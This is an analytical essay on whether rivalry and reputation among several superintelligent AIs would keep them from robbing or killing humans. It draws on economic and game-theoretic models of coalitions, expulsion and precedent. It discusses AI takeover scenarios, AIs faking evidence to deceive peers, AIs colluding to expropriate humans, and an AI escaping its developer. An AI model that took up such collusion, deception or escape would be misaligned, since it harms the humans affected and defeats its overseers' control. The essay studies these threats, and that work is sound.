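# Would Rival AI Systems Judge One Another by How They Treat Humans?

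## The claim that rivalry among AI systems could protect humans

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that rivalry among powerful AI systems could keep humans safe, even if none of those systems cared about humans. They picture a future in which several AIs, each far more capable than any person, hold power, do business with one another, and have to decide how far to trust each other. If one AI robbed or killed humans, the others might worry that it would turn on them too. An AI that foresaw this reaction would have a selfish reason to leave humans alone.

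Most work on AI safety tries to protect humans through alignment, the attempt to build AIs whose goals match those of their makers or of humans in general. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models how an extremely misaligned AI would deal with people. This AI is not hostile to humans, but it gives their welfare zero weight. It might, for example, want to make as many paperclips as it can, and humans would matter to it because they own the zinc it needs. The claim about rivalry is most important in this case, since an AI that already valued humans would treat them well without pressure from its peers.

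Chakrabarti (2025) made the case to the AIs themselves in *Epistle to the Successor*, an open letter revised from a 2023 version by James D. Miller and three co-authors. Chakrabarti hopes the letter will enter the training data of future systems. One of its many arguments is that an AI uncertain of its future supremacy may someday need others to respect its property. Sustaining humanity, Chakrabarti suggests, would "serve as evidence or signal to prospective future collaborators".

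### The argument step by step

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Several AI systems hold power, and none of them can defeat all the others combined.
2. Each AI gains from dealings with the others that go ahead only while the others trust it.
3. Each AI can see how the others treat humans.
4. An AI that sees a peer harm humans trusts that peer less.
5. Harming humans therefore costs an AI more in lost trust than it gains.

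Step 1 describes a multipolar world. In a draft paper on how many superintelligent AIs to expect, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein contrast this with a unipolar world, in which a single AI shapes the future. The AIs need not be equal in every respect, but the argument works best if they have parity, meaning roughly equal power. Both sides of the debate assume that humans will be much weaker than any of the AIs, and they disagree about whether a balance of power among the AIs would help humans.

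Steps 2 to 4 concern reputation, which is what others expect of an agent because of what they know of its past conduct. A bad reputation hurts because others can refuse to deal with whoever has it. The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a book chapter in favour of many AIs that hold one another in check, describes the same mechanism among people, where refusing to hire someone who has broken a contract is a powerful means of enforcement that doesn't require a court.

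Step 3 is more doubtful than it looks because an AI could deceive its peers about how it treats humans. It could keep humans in wretched conditions and show its peers a smiling population, or kill them and fabricate evidence that they were alive. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence) raises this worry about a related argument, in which the observers are alien civilisations or the operators of a simulation in which the AI may be running. Such observers might see an AI that had destroyed its creators as ruthless and shun it. The essay acknowledges that it has no strong answer to the problem of faked evidence. Rival AIs on the same planet would have a much better view than aliens, so deceiving them should be harder, but still possible.

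The last step depends on an unstated assumption that the AI's expected loss exceeds its gain. Even if steps 1 to 4 all hold, an AI might accept losing a little trust in order to gain a great deal of land and energy.

### Why repeated dealings make a reputation valuable

Suppose a used-car dealer earns $1,000 by selling a sound car and $2,500 by selling a broken one as sound. A taxi firm buys a car from this dealer, and after each purchase there is a 90 per cent chance that it will want another. If the dealer cheats the firm once, the firm never comes back. Honesty earns the dealer an average of $10,000 over ten sales, while cheating on the first sale earns only $2,500. If the chance of another purchase is *p*, honesty earns an average of $1,000/(1 − *p*), which is more than $2,500 whenever *p* is above 0.6.

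Now a traveller stops to buy a car. She cannot tell a sound engine from a bad one, and she will never return. The dealer would earn an extra $1,500 by cheating her, and she could not punish him for it. But the taxi firm may hear the story, and its future purchases are worth $9,000 to the dealer. If there is more than a one-in-six chance that the news would drive the firm away, the dealer does better to treat the traveller fairly. The firm therefore protects her, without intending to, only if it expects a dealer who cheats travellers to cheat taxi firms eventually, rather than regarding travellers as a separate matter.

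Humans among powerful AIs would be in roughly the traveller's position. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to a book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives two reasons why humans could not rely directly on an AI's concern for its reputation. They could not punish a superintelligence that broke its word. They also could not tell beforehand which AIs will keep their promises, because they cannot read an AI's mind well enough to work out what it will do once it has matured. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such an AI to a car salesman who is honest in front of mechanics and dishonest to anyone who looks gullible.

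They also doubt that an AI would share the human sense of honour. They argue that humans evolved a general distaste for cheating because natural selection could not easily produce people who keep their word only when their long-term reputation is at stake, and that AI training is unlikely to happen to produce the same distaste. Human honour has also often failed when one side was much more powerful, as when European colonists broke treaties with Native American tribes that could no longer resist.

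Weak parties sometimes have leverage of their own, and Thompson models how far it might go. In the first version, the AI either buys zinc from humans or steals it. It would most like to steal without being punished, but it prefers buying to being punished for stealing, so a credible threat of punishment makes it buy. Thompson then removes the threat but lets humans move from one AI's territory to a rival's, and the AI limits what it takes to keep them from leaving. A patient AI takes only part of what humans make even if it has no rivals, because ruined people would produce little for it to take later. In the bleakest version, the AI has no long-term stake in humanity, and humans threaten to produce only enough to subsist. An AI that wants more has to pay for goods before they are made.

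In every version, though, humans produce or own something that the AI wants. The claim about reputation is stronger because it would also cover humans who have nothing to sell. Rival AIs restrain one another in Thompson's model too, but they do so by competing for human output, and their opinions of one another's trustworthiness play no part.

### Why a peer might care, and why it might not

Writers have offered three reasons why an AI might react to a peer's mistreatment of humans. It might treat the act as character evidence, which shows how the peer would behave toward others. It might fear the precedent, as the economist Robin Hanson has argued, because an act against one party makes similar acts against other parties easier to coordinate and more expected. Or it might value humans and oppose the harm for their sake.

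Chakrabarti's letter draws on all three. It includes the signal to future collaborators and warns that another group of humans may have built a rival AI that shares human values and is hiding, so an attack on humans could start a war the attacker might lose. Its version of the point about precedent is unusual. An AI will probably create further agents, some of them too distant to control, and would later want them to follow a norm against eliminating one's creators. Sparing humanity would be a step towards that norm.

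Critics expect the AIs to reach an agreement that gives humans nothing. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two AIs that divide the world between them, each promising to leave the other's share alone unless they negotiate a trade. Neither AI needs to reserve a share for humans, who could put up little resistance, and neither would see the other as a thief for taking from them, just as a person wouldn't consider a man a thief for collecting eggs from his own hens. Parity and reputation could work well between the AIs without benefiting humans.

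### Why a single dominant AI would remove the question

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy. An AI in that position has no peers and needs nobody's trust, so the risk of losing trust would not deter it from mistreating humans. Human safety then depends on what the AI wants and on whatever humans can still offer it.

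Yudkowsky and Soares treat any amount of powerful cognitive machinery as a single AI if it does not seriously compete with itself. A million copies of one system, all working toward the same end, would therefore count as one AI, and they would have no reason to police one another on humanity's behalf. Separate AIs might also become one by building a joint successor or fusing their minds.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a simple model of whether rivals would survive long enough to matter. They assume that the first powerful AI will want to disable all potential competitors as soon as it can. Three durations then decide the outcome: the time *A* that the first AI needs to plan and carry out an attack, the time *D* that the second needs to put up a defence, and the lag *L* by which the second AI's development trails the first's. One AI ends up alone if

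*A* < *L* + *D*.

The defender starts late, so its defence must take less time than the attack by more than the lag. Nobody knows how long the lag, the attack or the defence would last, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assign them probability distributions. With an average lag of 60 units of time, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, a single AI is almost certain. With a lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and the same defence time, the probability of a single AI falls to about 0.003. They argue provisionally that attacks will often take less time than defences, which would favour a single AI. They base this partly on research on computer security, where attackers seem to have the advantage when both sides invest little. Yudkowsky and Soares think the matter is too hard to predict.

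On balance, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein would still prefer several AIs to one. They imagine that each new AI has a one-in-ten chance of sharing human values. A single ruling AI would then probably not share them, whereas in a large population of AIs about a tenth would side with humanity, and humans might gain further influence as weak members of a coalition. A tenth may be too few to protect anyone, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein themselves say that human survival depends on a critical mass of friendly AIs or a place in some alliance. They also concede that several AIs could fight long wars in which humans die as bystanders, a danger that a single AI would not pose.

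### The position in late 2026

Several developers now have leading models of similar ability. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine evaluations, covering knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, into a single Intelligence Index. Anthropic's newest model, released in November 2026, leads the index with 65 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports 62 points for OpenAI's second-place GPT-6.2 Astra, up from its predecessor's 57, and 60 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The three companies are therefore within five points of one another. In late October, Google's best model scored 50, eight points behind the leader at the time, so the gaps can shrink within weeks. A separate index from the research group Epoch AI shows similarly close scores for slightly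 older models. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

However, close test scores are weak evidence of future parity. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model compares the time by which one system lags another with the time an attack takes, so a lead of a few weeks could be decisive if an attack took days.

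Today's models also do not deal with one another in the way the claim requires, because they are products. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens (fragments of text) of input to Claude Fable 5.2 and $40 per million of output. *Against Coercion* (2026), a paper in favour of rights for AIs that qualify as agents, describes current systems as the property of their developers. A company decides what its model may do, which other systems it works with and when to withdraw it. The model has no resources that a rival could seize, and it cannot break off relations with a rival on its own. The claim therefore concerns later systems that are independent enough to own things, choose their partners and lose something when those partners leave.

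## Whether taking from humans would mark an AI as a thief

Suppose one of several independent AIs seizes land and power stations that belong to humans. The other AIs have lost nothing, but they might conclude that it takes from anyone who cannot stop it, or only that it takes from humans. The argument for human safety depends on the first conclusion, because only then does the seizure give the other AIs reason to think it might take from them too.

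### Letters to a future AI

*An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (Miller, Häggström and colleagues, 2023) warned a future AI that other AIs might see taking human possessions as a violation of property rights, which would erode trust and make trade less rewarding. Chakrabarti's 2025 revision of the letter left out that warning and kept only the milder point about a signal to later partners.

Chakrabarti's advice depends on the AI seeing value in markets as well as doubting its own supremacy. It also assumes a system of law or enforcement, ultimately backed by force, that all relevant parties accept or at least tolerate. The passage doesn't explain why the AIs' system would cover human property as well as their own. A reader commenting on Miller and colleagues' letter raised the same difficulty. Writing as an AI that wants only to make squiggles, the reader asked why other AIs that care nothing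 for humans would trust it less in their own dealings for mistreating humans.

One answer is that an AI may someday meet something stronger, which might treat the AI as the AI treated those weaker than itself. A simple model has a line of civilisations, each stronger than the last. When a civilisation meets the one below it, it can share, so that both gain 2 units, or grab, so that it gains 3 and the weaker one gets nothing. A civilisation in the middle of the line collects 4 units from its two meetings if everyone shares, but only 3 if everyone grabs. If each civilisation shares only with one that has itself shared, grabbing brings 1 extra unit at once but forfeits 2 later if a stronger civilisation turns up. If *q* is the chance of that happening, grabbing yields less than sharing on average when 2*q* > 1, which means when a stronger civilisation is more likely than not to turn up.

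However, universal grabbing is also stable, because a civilisation gains nothing by sharing if it expects its superior to grab anyway. The example therefore shows that the kinder rule could last once everyone followed it, but not that anyone would start following it. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* proposes that humans start it by broadcasting a request that aliens favour any AI that had treated its creators well, and a promise to do the same for AIs that aliens had built. Rival AIs could announce a similar rule to one another, but they would have no obvious reason to mention humans in it.

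A rule of this kind could work even if an AI's treatment of the weak revealed nothing about its character, since the stronger party would just be applying the rule. Without a rule, that treatment matters to the AI's peers only if they can learn something about the AI from it.

### The farmer and the hens

Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs would learn very little about one another from whether they took from humans. Nobody calls a man a thief for taking his hens' eggs, and in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* they conclude that an AI could likewise violate human property rights and respect those of other AIs without contradiction. They point out that human law protects animals only where human values and tastes favour it, as with pets and some ecosystems. They also imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice, and they expect the human residents to end up with almost all the real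 power. It is hard to picture those residents later distrusting one another because of what they did to the mice.

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* argues that an AI is unlikely to share the human sense of honour, and that even humans apply it selectively. All or nearly all known cultures have the idea of a promise, but not all expect people to keep promises made to strangers and foreigners. If training did give an AI some taste for keeping its word, the paper predicts that this taste would take a strange form that did humans no good.

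Yudkowsky and Soares use the Prisoner's Dilemma to explain when selective honesty is advantageous. In this game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Players who meet repeatedly can punish betrayal, but nobody can retaliate after the final round. The European powers that drove Native Americans off treaty land saw themselves as being in the final round with those tribes. They still had to deal with one another, but any damage they expected to their reputations was too small to stop them. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that these states' reputations were already tarnished. Another explanation is that no European government expected to find itself in a tribe's position. The case is therefore good evidence that peers can overlook such conduct when they feel safe, but weaker evidence about how peers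 would react if they felt at risk themselves.

People sometimes judge a man by how he treats an animal. Tannenbaum, Uhlmann and Diermeier (2011), in *Moral signals, public outrage, and immaterial harms*, asked 68 students to compare two men who had each discovered that his girlfriend was unfaithful. One beat up the girlfriend and the other beat up her cat. The students judged beating the woman the more immoral act, but thought the man who beat the cat had the worse character. In a second experiment, 273 adults each judged only one of the two men, on scales from 0 to 100. Those who rated the act gave the attack on the cat 73 for wrongness and the attack on the woman 80. Those who rated the person gave the man who beat the cat 61 for bad character and the man who beat the woman 51. People can therefore consider an act less wrong because of who the victim is and still treat it as stronger evidence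 of bad character.

Taking eggs is different because honest and dishonest farmers both do it, so it isn't evidence of whether a farmer is honest. Cruelty to animals, as Tannenbaum and colleagues note, predicts other antisocial and illegal behaviour. Rarity alone does not explain the difference. The students thought cat-beating was the less common act, but their ratings of how common it was were not reliably related to their judgments of character. An act is good evidence of bad character if untrustworthy agents do it much more often than trustworthy ones, and nobody yet knows whether that would be true of AIs seizing human property. An AI that cleared a city to build a solar farm would be more like the farmer than the man who beat the cat, since it would gain something useful and would not need to feel malice. The participants were also judging empathy, which AIs might neither have nor look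 for in one another.

Economists have studied the same problem in lending to governments, which creditors cannot easily force to repay. Some argue that if a default damages a government's reputation only with its lenders, the threat of that damage is too weak to support lending, because the government can default and then earn the market return by saving abroad. Cole and Kehoe (1998), in *Models of Sovereign Debt*, call such a reputation partial. In their model of general reputation, a government that seems untrustworthy in one relationship is distrusted in others too, and this can support large debts. The claim about rival AIs also requires a general reputation. An AI that could rob humans without losing other AIs' trust would have only a partial one.

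### A calculation with two types of AI

A small calculation shows when a reputation would carry over. Suppose there are two types of AI. Type U usually keeps its word to everyone, while Type S keeps its word only to those strong enough to retaliate. An observer that knows nothing about a peer gives each type a 50 per cent chance. Over a given period, a U has a 5 per cent chance of betraying humans and an S has a 60 per cent chance. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning would be the same with other numbers.

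The observer now sees its peer betray humans. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the peer is an S becomes

(0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.92.

The observer learns a great deal from this one act, but it may not matter. Because an S keeps faith with anyone who can retaliate, suppose that both types keep faith with their equals 95 per cent of the time. An observer that expects to remain an equal will then forecast a 95 per cent chance of fair dealing both before and after the betrayal. The betrayal makes it almost sure that its peer is an S, but gives it no reason to care. This example illustrates Yudkowsky and Soares's objection with numbers.

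The forecast changes if the observer might become weaker. Suppose a U would treat a weakened AI fairly 95 per cent of the time, and an S only 10 per cent of the time. (An S might treat a weakened AI worse than it treats humans if the AI had more worth taking.) Before the betrayal, the observer's chance of fair treatment if it weakened was 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10, or about 53 per cent. Afterwards it is 0.08 × 0.95 + 0.92 × 0.10, or about 17 per cent. Good treatment of humans would instead have raised the chance from 53 to about 70 per cent.

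| Forecast of fair treatment | Before | After the peer betrays humans | After the peer keeps faith with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the observer remains an equal | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| If the observer becomes weaker | 53% | 17% | 70% |

How much this matters depends on how likely the observer thinks a decline is. If it puts the chance at one in ten, its overall forecast falls only from about 91 to 87 per cent, and it may well carry on as before. Even a worried observer could keep selling electricity to an S for immediate payment. But it would hesitate over an alliance or a loan that might still be in force after it had weakened, so an AI that betrayed humans would mainly lose long-term deals.

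*Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that AIs can't assume they are equally strong. In the essay, an AI from Earth meets an alien AI and cannot tell which of them is more advanced. Letting the other examine its workings might expose weaknesses, so each has reason to look at how the other treated its creators. AIs from the same planet would know more about one another's present strength, but they would still be unsure how strong each would be a century later.

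An S that understood all this might treat humans well for as long as it wanted long-term partners. That would protect humans for a while, but some S-type AIs would still betray humans more often than U-type ones do. If every S betrayed humans as rarely as a U does, a betrayal would leave the odds at 50/50, observers would have no reason to react to it, and an S would again have nothing to lose by it.

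Good treatment is also weak evidence if the AI gives up almost nothing to provide it. The same essay compares such an AI to a philanthropist who spends a tiny fraction of a fortune to gain a good reputation. To prove itself, a U would have to make a sacrifice for humans that an S would not find worth making.

### Whether AIs would see themselves in humans

The calculation assumes that an AI that betrays weak humans would also betray weak AIs. The egg-taking objection allows for a third type, A, which betrays humans but never another AI, however weak. If the observer believes that every peer is either a U or an A, seeing humans betrayed does not lower its forecast, even if it is sure that it will decline. If it gives U a 50 per cent chance and S and A 25 per cent each, and an A betrays humans as often as an S does, its estimated chance of being treated fairly after a decline falls from 74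 to 56 per cent when it sees a betrayal. Conduct toward humans therefore matters only to peers who may lose parity, and only if they class humans with the weaker AIs they might become.

Philosophers have long argued over where that class ends. *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection* (Sugden, 2019) examines a passage in which David Hume imagined rational creatures too weak to resist people. Hume thought people would owe these creatures "gentle usage" out of humanity but would not be bound by justice in dealing with them, and that the creatures could own nothing against their masters' will. He added that European settlers had been tempted to see the native peoples of America in this way.

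Sugden's own model shows how the weak might still gain protection. It is based on a custom in some British working-class communities before the welfare state, where workers collected money for a colleague who fell ill. In each period, one randomly chosen worker is sick, and the others decide whether to contribute. Everyone starts in good standing. A worker who refuses to contribute to someone in good standing loses that status, and with it the right to be helped, until he next contributes as the rule requires. If the group is likely enough to stay together, each worker does better by contributing as long as the others do.

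*Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011), by the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf, discusses the complaint that justice based on mutual benefit leaves out the most vulnerable. Vanderschraaf later extended the model to include people who can never contribute. In Sugden's version, these people are always in good standing under the rule. A worker who refuses to help one of them loses his own cover for illness, so helping is still in his interest, provided there are not too many of them. This is very close to the claim about rival AIs. The workers who might fall ill correspond to AIs that might lose parity, and the members who can never contribute correspond to humans.

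Sugden doubts that self-interest would create such a rule, because a person who can give help gains nothing from an agreement with one who cannot. But once workers have a rule for themselves, they may extend it to people who cannot contribute. "Everyone who is not sick should contribute" easily becomes "everyone who is not sick should contribute if they can", and workers may also think it inhumane to exclude those who cannot. Both explanations rely on human psychology. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* distinguishes whether such a system can protect the vulnerable from whether it must, and concedes that the protection is contingent.

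The proviso about numbers, that dependent members must not take too much of the others' resources, is also a problem for humans. Chakrabarti argues that maintaining the Earth's ecosystem would take a tiny part of an advanced AI's resources. But respecting human property would take far more than keeping humans alive, because humans would begin by owning nearly everything. Yudkowsky and Soares expect all AIs to prefer an arrangement that ignores human property claims. AIs might therefore apply a rule against killing the weak to humans, but not a rule against robbing them.

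Some circumstances would make type A less plausible and type S more so. Suppose an AI borrows from a human pension fund and from a rival AI on identical terms, and defaults on the pension fund as soon as no court can make it pay. The rival has then seen what the borrower does with a contract it cannot enforce, and its own contract is the same. Shared institutions would have a similar effect. If one panel of arbitrators settled the claims of humans and AIs alike, an AI that ignored a ruling in a human's favour would give its peers reason to wonder what it would do with a ruling in theirs. (It would also set a precedent, which is a separate reason for concern.)

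Similar minds might matter too, especially to AIs that expect to become slow and obsolete compared with their successors. Chakrabarti tells the future AI that it learned from human culture and may think in partly human ways. But according to a footnote in the same letter, human norms developed among creatures with short lives and similar minds, and probably would not apply to an AI without significant changes.

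Weakness alone would not be enough to put humans in the same class as AIs. Hens are weak, but farmers keep them in barns without fearing that they will be kept there themselves. Nor would the amount of human suffering be enough, unless the peers cared about it for its own sake. Self-defence would also weaken the inference. An AI might attack humans because it feared that they would build a rival to it, a danger that *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* raises. If a U would have done the same, the attack would not help its peers to tell a U from an S. Every AI might also think that nobody should honour some human property claims. The clearest example is a developer's claim to own the AI itself. An AI that escaped from its developer would have broken the law, but peers that had escaped from theirs would be unlikely to consider it a thief.

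## The fear of being the next target

An AI might be sure that its peers would never cheat another AI and still have a reason not to help them rob humans. The robbery would set a precedent and make another easier to organise, and the next target might be an AI. This fear is about what the AIs could do together afterwards and doesn't require any of them to have a bad character, so it could at least partly survive the objection about the farmer and the hens.

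### Short people, tall people and retirees

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines a society transformed by uploads, computer copies of human brains that can work faster than people and multiply almost at will. Hanson asks what would stop uploads from seizing everyone else's property, and compares this with asking what stops short people from killing all the tall people tonight. Most societies contain many groups that could take over by force if their members acted together. According to Hanson, short people hold back partly because they have tall friends, and partly because blond people might be next and nobody knows where the killing would end. A footnote extends the argument to AIs capable of wanting to revolt.

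Hanson returned to the subject in 2009, when readers of his blog kept raising the possibility that robots would exterminate humans. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, he takes retirees as his new example and explains why other people don't agree to kill them and take their savings. Such an attack is hard to organise, so the victims must own enough to make it worthwhile. The first attack also makes later ones easier to organise, which gives each attacker more reason to fear becoming a victim. Hanson counts this fear among the drawbacks of the first attack.

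Exterminating a group is even more harmful and risky if its members have close ties to everyone else. They would hear of the plan early, and they could retaliate against the planners, propose a different victim or fight. Killing them would also disrupt many other people's business and distress those who cared about them. Hanson's reassurance about robots therefore depends on the robots remaining well integrated into society, gaining power gradually and peacefully, and respecting at every step the law that keeps the peace among humans and among robots. Under those conditions, Hanson sees no more reason for them to exterminate humans than people now have to exterminate everyone over 100.

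Retirees are an imperfect comparison. Most workers expect to grow old and many love their parents, so they would have reasons to spare retirees even if no other group could be targeted next. An AI will not become human as it ages, and it may not love anyone.

One of Hanson's readers objected that genocide has not been rare over the past two centuries. In his 1994 essay, Hanson gives a partial answer, that violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their masters. That may explain many of the exceptions, but it is not comforting, because humans and AIs could end up further apart than any two groups of people have ever been.

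There is some evidence that attacks on one group lead to attacks on others. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), a survey of research on dictatorships, notes that many elected leaders began their path to autocratic power by taking the vote from certain groups or eliminating them. It also cites a model in which the politician who starts this process may not be the one who ends up in charge. However, a leader who sets out to become a dictator would probably have attacked several groups anyway, so the order of events alone cannot show that the first attack made the later ones easier.

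### Why a majority is hard to turn

Law can work as a very large alliance. Suppose no member of a group is stronger than all the others combined. Without law, whichever coalition is strongest at the moment can rob everyone else, and the fighting never ends. The members can escape this by promising in advance to side with the victim of any attack by a minority, so that the attackers always face a stronger majority. Such an alliance could protect even helpless members, as long as it keeps most of the power.

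Now suppose that one AI in this alliance wants to rob the humans. It needs AIs with more than half of the total power to change sides at about the same time, so it begins by describing its plan to a second AI. The second AI can join or report the plan. If it reports, the alliance punishes the first AI. If it keeps quiet and someone else finds out, it may be punished too. The danger to the conspirators, which doesn't depend on human psychology, grows with each recruit, because any recruit could inform on the others and a larger conspiracy is easier to notice and more alarming to those outside it.

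An AI might also hesitate because of the precedent, even if it were certain that the plan would succeed. Afterwards it would belong to a smaller group that had just robbed a minority and got away with it. Each member would be more willing to join another robbery because it would now expect the others to join. Some AIs might be confident that they would always be on the winning side, but the plan needs a majority of the power, and each AI that lacks this confidence makes a majority harder to assemble.

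In this account, human weakness is less of a problem than it seems, because the rule's strength depends on how many strong parties uphold it and how hard it would be to win over enough of them. Millions of agents could hardly plot in secret, but three AIs that held most of the power might need only a short conversation to agree to break the rule, as Russia, Prussia and Austria needed only each other's consent to partition Poland.

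It is hard to tell how much of the peace among people comes from obstacles of this kind. Most people would not rob the elderly even if they could do it safely, so the safety of the elderly is weak evidence of what law would achieve among agents without compassion. Groups that many people would happily rob, such as criminals, foreigners in wartime, hated minorities and the dead, are a better test. Governments have often treated the living groups terribly and taken their property under some legal pretext, though perhaps less completely than they could have without law. The dead do rather well, considering they cannot retaliate, and courts still carry out their wills. But their heirs are alive and can sue, and most people who might want to change the rule hope that someone will respect their own wishes.

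### The line between humans and AIs

Short people who join together to rob tall people have reason to worry about who will be robbed next, because height has no obvious cutoff. The line between humans and AIs might be much clearer. If every AI regarded humans as a special case, AIs could rob humans together without expecting to rob one another later.

A clear line between AIs and humans would weaken both obstacles to turning a majority. AIs would find it easier to attack together because each could expect the others to side with AIs against humans. The line would be a focal point, an arrangement that agents settle on because each expects the others to. The AIs would need fewer secret messages, and so there would be fewer chances for someone to inform on them. They would also have less to fear from one another after the attack, since there might be no other division as obvious.

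How safe the AIs felt would depend on what else divided them. Two of five AIs might share a developer, or one might be a generation older than the rest and cost far more to run. The older AI might expect to be singled out next, which would give it more reason than its newer peers to defend humans. An AI that expected to be obsolete in ten years might already reason the same way.

Humans would therefore be safer if the line between them and AIs were blurred. Uploads, people with computer implants and AIs of very different abilities would make it harder to say where one side ended. Trade and friendship across the line would make it less obvious who would side with whom. In 1994, Hanson similarly advised people to let uploads live and work among them, and lend and sell through the same institutions. He thought that banishing uploads to space or the seas might be unwise, and that treating them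 as property or taxing them especially heavily might be worse. *The case for AI property rights* argues that by expropriating humans, AIs would set a precedent that weakened their own property rights.

This advice conflicts with some obvious ways of protecting humans. For example, a law that let only humans own land would give humans an advantage while they could enforce it. But it would also draw a sharp line between humans and AIs, and the AIs would have a shared grievance when enforcement failed. Today's law draws a similar line by treating AI systems as their developers' property.

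### How much risk is too much

A short calculation shows how strong the fear would have to be. Suppose an AI owns a share *a* of the world's property and would gain a further share *g* by joining the seizure. Joining would also add a risk *r* that it later loses everything. If it refuses, and its refusal prevents the seizure, it keeps *a*. If it joins, it has *a* + *g* with probability 1 − *r*, and otherwise nothing. It should refuse when

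(1 − *r*)(*a* + *g*) < *a*,

which is the same as

*r* > *g*/(*a* + *g*).

If five AIs own 19 per cent of all property each and humans own the remaining 5 per cent, dividing the human share equally would give each AI 1 more percentage point. An AI should then refuse to join if joining adds a risk of more than 1/20, or 5 per cent. If the AIs own 10 per cent each and humans own 50, each AI would gain 10 percentage points and should refuse only if the added risk is more than 10/20, or 50 per cent.

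The threshold equals the human share in both examples. If *n* equal AIs divide the human share *h* equally, each gains *h*/*n* and ends up with 1/*n* of everything, so the threshold is *h* however many AIs there are. The fear of being next therefore protects humans much better when their share is small. Humans will start out owning nearly everything, so the most dangerous period may come after AIs become strong enough to take this wealth but before humans become a small part of the economy.

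The rule also assumes that the AI's refusal makes a difference. If four other AIs can rob the humans without the fifth, they will set the precedent whatever the fifth does. By staying out, the fifth gives up its share and may even become the natural next target. An AI that fears the precedent needs to stop the seizure, which it can do only if the others need its help or it can organise enough resistance.

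The AI might also gain from later robberies. Suppose that the five AIs, now with 20 per cent each, pick one of themselves at random and divide its property among the rest. Each has a four-in-five chance of ending up with 25 per cent and a one-in-five chance of ending up with nothing. On average, each still holds 20 per cent, more than the 19 per cent it had before the humans were robbed. An AI that cares only about its average holdings therefore has no reason to fear a series of random robberies, unless the fighting destroys property or it thinks it is more likely than its peers to be the victim.

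An AI that is averse to large losses would behave differently. Suppose it values property by the square root of the amount, so that four times as much is only twice as good. When humans own 5 per cent, this AI should leave them alone if it thinks the chance of a later robbery among the AIs is above about 24 per cent. When humans own 50 per cent, it should join the seizure unless it expects at least three such robberies. By contrast, an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, like the one Thompson imagines, may have no aversion to risk, because it values the billionth paperclip as much as the first.

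Patience also matters, because the gain from seizing property is immediate and the danger comes later. Egorov and Sonin illustrate this with a ruler who would like to share some power with the middle class, because people with more secure property invest more and pay more tax. But the middle class would then use its new power to introduce full democracy, the outcome the ruler likes least. A patient ruler therefore refuses the reform, while an impatient one accepts it for the immediate benefit. An AI that cared mainly about the near future would likewise seize human property despite the danger of setting a precedent.

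Even patient rulers misjudge where a first step will lead. Egorov and Sonin report that the political scientist Daniel Treisman examined every transition to democracy since 1800 and found that more than two-thirds came about by mistake. For instance, rulers called elections they expected to win or started wars that they lost. AIs may foresee consequences better than dictators do, but the fear of being next can restrain only those who recognise the danger in time.

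### A model of who would be next

So far the chance of another round has been an assumed number. In 2008, Egorov and Sonin published a model with the economist Daron Acemoglu that derives this chance from how much power each party has. They designed the model for dictatorships, where no court can make members of a ruling group keep their promises to one another. Independent AIs with no authority above them would be in a similar position.

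In the version that Egorov and Sonin give in their survey, the rules are as follows:

1. Each party has a known amount of power.
2. Any group with more than half of the total power can expel everyone else.
3. The remaining parties divide the power of those they expelled in proportion to their own, and may then expel more of their number.
4. When the expulsions stop, the remaining parties share everything in proportion to their power.

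Everyone can foresee the later rounds, so no party will support an expulsion that leads to its own. Expulsions stop when the remaining group is a self-enforcing coalition, meaning that no subgroup has both the power to expel the rest and reason to expect to hold together afterwards.

These coalitions can be found by starting with the smallest. A single party is self-enforcing because there is nobody left to expel. Two parties of unequal power are never self-enforcing, since the stronger can expel the weaker and keep everything. Three parties hold together if none is stronger than the other two combined. Any two could expel the third, but the weaker of the two would be expelled next, so it has reason to refuse.

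Suppose three AIs have powers of 3, 4 and 5. None has more than half of the total, and the weaker member of any pair would be foolish to help expel the third, because it could be expelled next. So the three stay together, although none trusts the others and each would like to have everything.

If humans with a power of 0.1 are added, the three AIs can easily expel them, and they know that they can stop there, because they form a self-enforcing coalition without humans. Two of the AIs would not gain by keeping the humans and expelling the third AI. For example, if the AIs with powers of 3 and 4 did so, the AI with 4 would be stronger than the other AI and the humans combined and would expel them both. The three AIs therefore expel the humans, and none of them has any reason to fear being next.

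Give the humans a power of 2 instead, and the outcome changes. The humans and the AIs with 3 and 4 now form a group that would hold together, because 4 is less than 2 + 3. They have 9 units of power between them, enough to expel the AI with 5. The three AIs could still expel the humans and hold together, but the two weaker AIs would do worse that way. The AI with 4 would get 4/12 of everything, or 33 per cent, in a coalition of AIs, and gets 4/9, or 44 per cent, in the coalition with humans. The AI with 3 gets 33 per cent instead of 25. The strongest AI is therefore the one to go. (The humans and the AIs with 4 and 5 would hold together too, but their total of 11 would leave smaller shares for the humans and the AI with 4.)

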